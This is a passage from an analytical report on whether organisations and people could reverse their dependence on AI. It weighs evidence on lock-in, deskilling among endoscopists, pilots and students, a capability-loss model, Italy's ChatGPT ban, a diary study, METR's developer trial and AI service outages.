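David's claim of a large, easy gain looks weak after this, but his explanation of how QWERTY won has held up better. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of independent typing teachers. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but didn't argue that they did. They also inferred from the fierce competition among manufacturers that QWERTY must have been the most effective layout. Their inference is plausible, but a lead in trained typists would also explain QWERTY's sales.

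Experiments also give some support to the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory work by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for cases of people in a market staying with an inferior product over time and found none. They concluded that theorists worry about this kind of lock-in far more than real markets justify. This is evidence against lock-in as a general tendency, but an experiment can hardly reproduce the years of training or the staff dismissals that would make leaving AI expensive.

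### What the sceptics' argument means for AI

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, turned their criticism into a general argument. Sometimes history influences which product wins but does no harm. Sometimes people regret the result, but they couldn't have foreseen it, or changing it would cost more than it is worth. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often stay with a harmful result when people know of a better one and could afford to reach it, because anyone who spots such an opportunity can make money from it. In Arthur's second example, the owner of technology B could sell it below cost until enough people used it, then raise the price.

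Puffert replies that buyers and suppliers often can't foresee which technology will turn out better, so the worse one may be locked in before anyone knows. He adds that David and Arthur used "lock-in" for outcomes that people can't remedy, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

For AI, the sceptics' argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because people could still be left in an arrangement they regret. If getting out costs more than it is worth, the sceptics regard staying as the efficient choice, and the dependence continues. In the example of the 100 users, leaving together would gain each person 2 a year, or 200 in all. The sceptics would say that somebody should organise the exit if doing so costs less than that gain is worth.

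It isn't obvious who would organise a move away from AI. The owner of a better keyboard can profit when people switch to it, but nobody owns the practice of working without AI, so nobody can sell it at a loss now and raise the price later. A trade association or a regulator could organise the exit, but would need a reason other than profit. Switching from QWERTY to Dvorak also only replaces one keyboard with another. So if harmful lock-in between rival products is rare, as Liebowitz and Margolis believe, that is encouraging for a firm that wants to change AI suppliers, but much less relevant to one that wants to do without AI.

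Work on AI from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to expect lock-in but doesn't measure the cost of leaving. Hila's paper is entirely theoretical and assigns no value to r. In their expert assessment *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) name path dependence as one mechanism that could amplify environmental harm from AI. They base their framework on a literature review and illustrate it with six interviews, two for each of three case studies. They say the interviews can't establish how common any pattern is.

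The exit cost is also hard to observe. A firm's accounts should show what it pays to run AI, and perhaps what it paid to adopt it, but the cost of leaving becomes clear only when someone leaves or prepares a serious estimate. Even removing a model, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's Claude, shows the cost of working without AI only if no other AI takes over the work.

A survey of firms could at least separate the two mechanisms. It could ask managers whether they would adopt their AI system again today and whether they plan to remove it. If they answer no to both, their firm is probably either in the gap between the adoption and exit thresholds or keeping the system because other firms keep theirs. Asking whether they would remove it if their partners and competitors did too would help distinguish these explanations.

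## Do people keep the skills they would need to work without AI?

The imaginary office that lost its AI could still handle a quarter of its 2,000 daily cases because its 50 workers could each do ten a day by hand, as many as they ever had. If years of relying on the software had slowed them to eight, the office could handle only a fifth and would need 200 more people, instead of 150, to keep up.

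Deskilling can happen when an experienced worker loses an ability through lack of practice, or when a newcomer who starts out with AI never acquires it. A refresher course might be enough for the experienced worker, but the newcomer needs full training and somebody to give it. An office that has used AI for three years probably still employs many people who once worked without it, but after thirty years most of them will have retired.

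### Endoscopists with and without AI

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence about experienced workers. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of endoscopists' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video.

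*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, doctors worked with or without the AI depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. In unaided examinations, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the change (795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent in the three months after it (648 examinations). Allowing for chance, the true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

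But AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, so the doctors may have been busier and their patients may have been different. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably still affected the result. She also notes that the study didn't record how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can greatly affect what they find.

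The examinations with AI add to the doubt. With the software on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points in randomised trials. The doctors may have become so much worse that AI made up only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

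Even if AI caused the whole decline, three months is a short time to forget a skill built over 28 years, especially as the doctors still did nearly half of their later examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and attributed it partly to overreliance. If he is right, the doctors would need to change a habit, which should be easier than relearning how to recognise an adenoma.

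### What the endoscopists could do once the AI had gone

A Norwegian trial comes closer to measuring reversal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

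| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times what they had been, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. Some lasting decline is therefore possible, though probably not one as large as in Poland, where the corresponding figure was 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

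The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. Their trial can't confirm this, because it didn't measure how the doctors performed without AI during the period when they had it. AI didn't help the experienced group, who may never have relied on it. The less experienced group benefited, but they were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final stage.

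A longer study also found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes the study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 colonoscopies. The research team included developers of the AI system, so an independent replication would be valuable.

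*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. None of these three studies recorded a decline and then followed the same doctors as they recovered. The evidence gives some reason to think experienced doctors could go back to working without this kind of AI, but it doesn't show how long a doctor with a proven loss of skill would need to recover it.

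### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots have used automation for decades, long enough for their own skills to fade. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that the automation usually does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and noticing that an instrument had failed.

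*The enrichment paradox*, the paper whose mathematical model predicts that a civilisation could lose a capability almost permanently, attributes the contrast to practice. Pilots still fly by hand for perhaps 5 to 15 minutes of each flight, but leave some of the mental work entirely to the computers. This seems plausible, though Casner's team tested pilots already used to automation and didn't have scores from earlier in their careers, so some of them may always have been weaker at the mental tasks.

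If practice is the explanation, using AI in offices could weaken some skills more than others. A clerk who only approves the software's decisions may keep up her typing and her knowledge of the forms but get no practice at judging difficult cases. A test of routine work could then make her look better prepared for an outage than she is.

### Skills that people never learn

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how AI affects people who are still learning, using a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the pupils had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. During practice, one group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, another had only textbooks and notes, and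 a third used GPT Tutor. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* reports that GPT Tutor drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

When the pupils later worked without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. The GPT Tutor group largely avoided this drop. Both tools used GPT-4, so the difference came from how much of the work each left to the pupil.

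Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

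Most of the AI users asked for explanations and did much of the work themselves. About 9 per cent mainly had the AI write for them. When they had to write unaided a week later, their essays were no better than those of the students without AI. The students chose how to use the AI, so the weakest or least interested may have delegated most.

The experiment also gave both groups the same amount of time, whereas in ordinary life people may use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which draws on records from a commercial learning platform, found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned. Even if AI helps people learn more per hour, they can end up knowing less if they study for fewer hours.

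Research on work is also mixed. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another study, software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test without AI. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) followed six endoscopists into independent practice and found better results among those who had trained with AI (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*).

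The patent lawyers are an example of how a firm could misjudge its ability to work without AI. If it assessed only its senior staff, it might conclude that AI had improved everyone's skills, even though the juniors who would later have to take over had gained no skills they could use without it.

### A model of losing and regaining skill

None of these studies lasted long enough to show what decades of AI use would do. *The enrichment paradox* tries to fill the gap with an equation for human capability, H, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for full competence:

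dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The left side, dH/dt, is the speed at which capability changes. D is delegation, the share of tasks that people leave to AI. The part before the minus sign describes learning:

- α is the learning rate.
- H + ε makes learning faster for people who already know something. The small number ε, usually 0.01, stands for education or training that lets people start again from nothing.
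- 1 − H slows learning as people approach full competence.
- 1 − D is the share of tasks people still do themselves, since they learn only from those.

The last part, βHD, describes forgetting. It grows with the forgetting rate β, people's current capability H and the share of tasks they delegate D. In the paper's main simulations, α is 0.05 and β is 0.03 per time step. Someone with a capability of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of their tasks gains about 0.005 in capability per step. If they delegate half, they lose about 0.008.

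Another equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as H. When the AI is better than the person, K − H is positive and people delegate more, at a speed set by γ. The last term adds social pressure, which has strength δ and grows with D̄, the average delegation among everyone else. Delegation reduces practice, which lowers H and makes the AI look even better.

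The paper simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness, at different levels of AI capability (K). The people's average capability ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, 0.162 when K was 0.90, and 0.045 when K was 0.95. It fell most steeply near K = 0.85, which the paper calls a critical threshold. A slight improvement in AI near that point could therefore reduce human skill much more than an earlier improvement of the same size.

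The equations alone don't produce a threshold there. Without randomness, people who start with full skill and no delegation stay that way for any K below 1. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their tasks, so the threshold lies just above the point where AI becomes better than they are. The threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.93 in tests that varied five other settings, but those tests didn't vary the starting level. The paper calls the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis" that still needs testing.

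People can use the time AI saves to become good at something else. In an extended version of the model with two skills, there is a modest overall gain when AI is good at only one of them, but people lose both skills when AI is good at both. A new skill helps with reversal only if it is useful for doing the old work.

### How long recovery would take

*The enrichment paradox* claims that capability near zero is practically impossible to recover, even if people remove the AI completely. Its own equation doesn't support this. With no delegation, D is zero and the forgetting term disappears. The time needed to get from a starting capability H₀ to a target H₁ is then

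t = ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) ÷ ((1 − H₁)(H₀ + ε))] ÷ [α(1 + ε)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a target of 0.8 and ε = 0.01, the results are:

| Starting capability | Recovery time | Steps if α = 0.05 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.594 | 1.0/α | 20 |
| 0.162 | 3.0/α | 59 |
| 0.045 | 4.2/α | 84 |
| 0 | 5.9/α | 119 |

Skills do recover from a deep loss, but recovery takes about four to six times as long as it does from a moderate one. According to the paper, relearning is orders of magnitude slower than the original loss. Yet at the simulations' forgetting rate, the skill of people who delegated everything would take about 96 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.045, and only 84 to climb back.

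The paper also gives conflicting recovery times. In one passage, raising skill from zero to 0.5 takes about 2,000 steps, but the equation gives about 92 because learning speeds up as people regain skill. Even if learning stayed at its initial speed of αε, or 0.0005 a step, recovery would take only 1,000 steps. A separate sensitivity analysis reports 77.8 steps, which is almost exactly what the equation gives for a start at 0.01 instead of zero.

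Elsewhere the paper says that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, but the rates it estimates from school scores imply a much shorter recovery, because forgetting would also be slow. If those rates, α = 0.013 and β = 0.004, are yearly, ten years of complete delegation would reduce capability by only about 4 per cent. A society that started at 0.64, the level the paper assigns to the average school score in 2003, would then recover in about eight years. Recovery from zero would take about 460 years.

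In the model, people stay trapped because they keep delegating. If they leave everything to AI, 1 − D is zero and they learn nothing, however good their training would have been. They also have a reason to keep delegating as long as AI is better than they are. If people recovered to 0.8 and then got back an AI with a capability of 0.9, they would probably start delegating again. The recovery would last only if someone kept limiting the AI's use or people became better than it.

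The loss is permanent only if ε and capability are both exactly zero, because nobody can then learn anything. In the model, forgetting alone never reduces capability to zero, but in practice the last person who knows a skill can die without teaching it. The paper's sensitivity analysis gives a recovery time of 28.0 steps for individuals who remember something (ε = 0.25) and 77.8 steps for an institution that has lost the skill. Manuals, training programmes and apprenticeships would bring the institution's recovery time closer to that of individuals.

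### How much practice would be enough?

The same simulations test what happens if people have to do some of their work without AI. At K = 0.9, capability ends at 0.159 with no such rule and at 0.305 if people do 20 per cent of tasks themselves, or one day in five. *The enrichment paradox* correctly describes this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but the simulated people start at about 0.8, so they still lose more than 60 per cent of what they had. They also end well below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience. Only the strictest rule tested, doing 40 per cent of tasks without AI, leaves them above it, at 0.528.

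Occasional AI failures also help in the simulations, because they force everyone to practise. If AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, capability ends at 0.346, compared with 0.127 if it never fails. The model includes the practice from these failures but not the harm they might do.

The 20 per cent figure also depends heavily on how quickly people forget compared with how quickly they learn. With delegation at 80 per cent, capability in the equation settles at about 0.92 if β is one-fiftieth of α, as in the paper's estimate for endoscopists. At the same level of delegation, it settles below 0.01 if β is three-fifths of α, as in the simulations. The simulations gave a higher figure, 0.305, because they make further assumptions, including that AI can do only about 70 per cent of tasks. Practising one day in five could therefore be ample for one job and almost useless for another. An employer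 who wanted to base practice rules on the model would first have to measure both rates for its own work.

### Where the model's numbers come from

*The enrichment paradox* estimated its forgetting rates from four studies, using one figure from each. For the Polish endoscopists, it calculated a rate of 0.02 a week from the 21 per cent relative fall in detection over 12 weeks. Any fall would have given some rate, so the model's match with the study doesn't test the model. The paper admits this, but argues that the same equation works across very different kinds of skill.

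The equation may not work even for the endoscopists. The calculation leaves out learning and treats the whole decline as forgetting. If the learning rate were 1.0 a week, as the paper assumes for these estimates, doctors who did nearly half of their examinations unaided should have stayed within about 5 per cent of full capability. If they learned nothing, their detection rate should have fallen by almost two-thirds within a year. Okumura and colleagues saw no fall in three years, although at a different centre.

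The other three estimates also have problems. The Turkish pupils scored lower than a control group on recently taught material, so the 17 per cent gap mostly reflects what they failed to learn rather than what they forgot. For drivers, the paper presented Dahmani and Bohbot's correlation between GPS use and declining spatial memory as a 30 per cent loss, but a correlation measures how closely two things go together, not how large either is. For pilots, it treated a 38 per cent failure rate on certain tasks as a 38 per cent loss of capability over a 20-year career. The failure rate could have been just as high if every pilot had become slightly worse at a task with a strict pass mark.

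The paper's main test uses 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in these scores. However, the test provides little evidence about AI because it uses the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation, and pupils in a country where more people went online didn't necessarily delegate their mathematics.

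The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the variation in such scores is between countries, and a country with high scores in 2003 probably still had fairly high scores years later. Simpler models fitted slightly better, but the paper favors its own because it has only three parameters, while the simpler ones have 16 or 30. Yet its equation also needs a starting level for each country, which three shared parameters can't provide. If those levels came from the data, the paper counted them as parameters for the rival models but not for its own. The scores also can't be used to test recovery, since none of these countries gave up the internet.

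The paper estimates K by dividing AI models' scores by those of human experts on four tests, which cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 scored 0.86 on this measure in March 2023, already above the threshold. The paper notes that a less generous estimate of its bar exam result would lower this to 0.83, just below the threshold. Because one disputed exam result can move K across the threshold, K is a poor guide to when a profession is in danger.

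An exam also leaves out much of what decides whether people delegate, such as who is liable for mistakes and whether the AI has access to the files. The paper caps the ratio at 1, so any AI that matches the experts on all four tests gets K = 1, and the model then predicts that people in every job will eventually delegate everything, whatever their skill. It would be better to start by testing the AI on a profession's actual tasks and recording how many of them people delegate.

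### How the US Navy relearned to steer by the stars

Institutions have brought back skills they had stopped teaching. In 1998, the US Naval Academy dropped its course on celestial navigation, which is working out a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon. GPS had made the skill seem unnecessary. The academy started teaching it again in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS.

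Many officers who trained in the years between had never learned the skill at the Naval Academy, so they needed more than a refresher. But the US Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching it, because its students needed it for their Coast Guard licences. In the model's terms, the Navy's ε was therefore well above zero.

The Navy kept GPS, so it regained a fallback without reversing its dependence. Officers who have taken a course in celestial navigation may still be unable to navigate a whole fleet by the stars at an acceptable speed. The Navy also had an advantage that many users of AI wouldn't have, because the stars and the mathematics had barely changed since 1998. An insurer bringing back manual claims handling after 17 years would probably find that its old manuals described forms, laws and products that no longer existed.

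## What happens when people lose access to AI?

About a fifth of American firms use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, and TechInformed reports an official estimate of just over 21 per cent for the second quarter. Older figures aren't comparable because the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

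Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the firms that use it account for 32 per cent of employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper. Surveys of individuals give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent used generative AI for work in November 2025.

Large companies are also adopting agents, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40 per cent of respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion said their company was scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share among smaller companies stayed at 22 per cent.

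These figures don't measure dependence, because they count both a firm whose marketing staff ask a chatbot for slogans and an office that has dismissed half its clerks as users. The first kind seems to be much more common. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, and that only 2 per cent of firms had made AI-related job cuts. Cuts were more common where firms used AI in more functions and spent more on it, as one would expect if absorption has begun in a minority of them.

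Absorption can also happen without job cuts. In the McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. If such a firm gave up AI, it would have to maintain that software by hand or buy the product.

To find out how much people depend on AI, researchers have to see what happens when they lose it.

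### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned on 28 April. Italian software developers lost the chatbot overnight while developers elsewhere in Europe kept it, which gave economists something close to an experiment. However, ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so people had barely had time to adapt to it. It was also weaker than today's tools, since it answered questions in a chat window, whereas coding agents can now carry out whole tasks.

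*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. The main measure was releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. For the first two working days after the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to publish a release on a given day. The rate then recovered. Broader measures of their activity didn't change significantly.

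Meanwhile, Italians searched more for virtual private networks and made more use of Tor, both of which can hide a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the dip probably came from time spent getting round the ban. If so, it reflects time lost regaining access to AI rather than the effect of working without it.

The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced this analysis with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, although Italian developers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests attached to a project). After the ban, less experienced developers were about 8 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of the changes they suggested.

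Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people did better without ChatGPT because its mistakes were hard for beginners to spot and slow to fix. They cite Kabir and colleagues, who found errors in 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found that users overlooked these errors 39 per cent of the time. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that the ban reduced Italian developers' output by 6.4 per cent. Novices' output fell by 15.2 per cent, while that of more experienced developers did not change significantly. However, moderately experienced developers took up fewer new programming languages, so the ban may have slowed their learning.

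| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Period with the ban | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Compared with | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Less experienced group | Accounts opened since 2017, about half of users | Newest quarter of accounts |
| Main measure | Whether a user produced anything that day | Amount produced each week |
| Effect on that group | Up about 8% | Down 15.2% |

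Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to the length of time studied, since a few days can't capture a software project's cycles of design, coding and testing. That can't be the whole explanation, because they already find output 7.9 per cent lower in the first week of the ban, which includes all four working days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

The definition of a beginner probably matters too. Someone who joined GitHub in 2018 would count as less experienced in one paper but be close to the average Italian user in the other. Still, adding intermediate developers to the novices should only shrink a fall in output, not turn it into a rise. The choice of measure could also explain some of the gap, because recording only whether a developer produced anything that day would miss a halving of the code they wrote. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when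 they count the amount of activity instead, so the two findings remain hard to reconcile.

Neither team knew who had used ChatGPT, so both averaged the effect over everyone, including people who had never tried it. If only half of the novices had been using it and the ban affected only them, a 15.2 per cent average fall would mean a fall of about 30 per cent among those users. Some people also evaded the ban, which would make the measured effect too small.

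It is also unclear how many developers switched to another AI tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Europe. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, which completes code, was still available. To look for signs of switching, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it didn't. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in the supported languages and 8.5 per cent in the others. They consider these falls too similar to suggest much switching.

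According to one study of a ChatGPT ban, novices hadn't fully recovered four weeks after access returned. Their output over those weeks averaged 8.5 per cent below what it would otherwise have been, with a plausible range from about 17 per cent below to 1 per cent above. That average could also reflect a poor first week and a full recovery by the last. Even if the shortfall was real, it doesn't show how novices would manage without ChatGPT, because they had it back by then. The shortfall may have arisen because they abandoned projects during the ban or took time to return to the tool.

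### A diary of going without

The Italian data show how much code people produced but not what they did when they wanted help. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study of ten people in South Korea who were asked to give up language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for four working days. All ten were frequent users who scored high on a questionnaire about dependence. Six were students, and the others included a junior software developer and a private English teacher.

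Participants who lost access to AI put off some tasks, gave up others and accepted lower standards. A graduate student stopped polishing her English messages to her professor. Web searches that had once seemed simple felt laborious. Several people underestimated how long jobs would take. An English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime to find materials. Some avoided asking colleagues for help because they didn't want to be a nuisance, but two who did ask found people more helpful than AI.

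Participants also said they understood their work better when they had to reason it out themselves, and felt that the results were more their own. Having less time made them choose which tasks mattered. This made the graduate student, who saw herself as a researcher and not a programmer, more certain that learning to write code without AI wasn't worth the effort. A period without AI can therefore help people decide which skills to recover, and they may choose to keep using AI for some tasks.

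Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption as a sign that people had reorganised their work around instant help, not necessarily that they had lost skills. That fits much of what the participants described. The graduate student could presumably still write a decent email, but spending an hour on it no longer seemed reasonable when she was used to spending a few minutes. The developer, by contrast, said he couldn't catch a bug because he had got used to copying code back and forth without fully understanding it.

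Other people's use of AI also made abstaining harder, and students' own skills would not change this. One student's professor told him to use a language model to get paperwork over with, and another student thought that anyone who didn't use AI was only hurting himself.

The study followed only ten heavy users in one country, so it can't show how common any of these reactions are. The 200 diary entries also don't show how often the participants missed AI, because the instructions asked for at least five entries a day, which comes to exactly 200 for ten people over four days. Being asked to record every urge may also have made the participants notice AI's absence more than they would have in an ordinary outage.

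### Unwilling or unable?

By early 2026, researchers were struggling to recruit programmers willing to work without AI, even part of the time. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had run a trial in the first half of 2025 in which experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI. It began another trial that August with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

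More developers than before declined to take part in the study because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

Developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, which made METR's measurement less reliable. Returning developers finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI and new developers 4 per cent faster, but both ranges of uncertainty included no benefit. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger because those tasks were missing.

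The refusals are more relevant to reversal than the measured speeds. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most had programmed for years before these tools existed, and few are likely to have lost the ability to work without them. Apparently, they didn't think the extra time was worth it.

METR had also cut the developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which makes their refusals to work without AI harder to interpret. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If METR paid for all of that time, the developer would have earned an additional $900 for the extra 18 hours at the new rate, or $2,700 at the old one. Someone who would accept the extra work for $2,700 but not for $900 is still able to work without AI but unwilling to do so at the lower rate.

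METR believes that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut contributed. The held-back tasks give this some support, because low pay alone would have given developers no particular reason to withhold the tasks that AI could do fastest. But low pay also makes slow work less attractive, so the two causes can't be fully separated. METR could learn more by offering some developers the old rate of $150 an hour again, and it is considering higher pay for shorter experiments. If refusals became rare at the old rate, that would suggest developers had been unwilling to work without AI, and the pay they accepted would show roughly what it costs to persuade them.

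Some developers may also be refusing to give up a benefit that is smaller than they think. The 20-hour estimate is one person's guess, and METR warns that developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* proposes a theory of preference inversion, which it treats as worse than ordinary unwillingness to stop delegating. It applies only when a person prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it to the required standard without help, and denies or plays down the loss. Someone who can still do the task, or who knows what they have given up, is just delegating for convenience.

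Nobody in these studies clearly fits that description. METR's developers preferred to use AI, but most of them could probably still program without it. One Korean undergraduate comes closer, since she said she couldn't do a coding task without ChatGPT and had little will to learn. But she had never been able to do it, and she admitted this freely. The junior developer was just as frank about his weakness.

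This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the people it describes might turn down a study that required them to work without AI, as some of METR's developers did. To find them, researchers would have to ask people how well they could do a task without AI and then test them on it. Doing much worse than they predicted would suggest that they had overlooked a loss of skill. But people who had never used AI might also overestimate themselves, so the test would need a comparison group.

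The paper does propose a test of the related idea that people cross a threshold beyond which resuming a task becomes much harder. Researchers would follow people with and without AI for a long time and regularly test them unaided. If skills declined steadily, the idea would be wrong, and if they held up for a while and then fell sharply, it would gain support. Researchers would have to analyse each person's results separately, because sharp falls at different times could look like a gradual decline when averaged. Nobody has yet run this test, and the paper presents its model as unproven.

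### When the service fails

An outage cuts off everyone who uses an AI service, including people who would never volunteer for a study. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) describes an analysis of faults that American users reported on the website Downdetector. Ookla, a company that analyses internet performance, counted a day as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its normal daily number of reports. The leading AI services had a total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

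The increase is large, but it measures complaints rather than hours of lost service. If Claude gained users quickly, reports on a bad day could have risen well above their earlier normal level even if its faults were no worse. People may also complain more about a service once their work depends on it. The counts suggest that outages now bother many more people, but they don't show how much of the change comes from less reliable services and how much from heavier use.

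Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Anthropic reported errors at 6.23 am Pacific time, the other two reported problems before 8 am, and all three had restored service by just after 10 am. SpaceX said an outage at its Memphis data centre had affected xAI's chatbot, Grok. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Some people suspected that Claude and Grok users had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it, but nobody has established a common cause.

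The outages on the morning of 3 September showed a weakness in relying on another AI model as a fallback. One of the Korean diarists was used to switching from ChatGPT to Grok when she wanted another view, and that morning she could have found both down. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told ITPro that companies should use several AI models and also keep ways of working that don't need them. Using several models might not have helped a company that relied on the three services that had outages that morning.

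Neither Ookla's counts nor the reports of 3 September show how much work the outages disrupted. A company could find out from its own records by comparing the work it finished during those hours with what it finishes on an ordinary morning, and checking how long it took to catch up.

### From a few days to a permanent withdrawal

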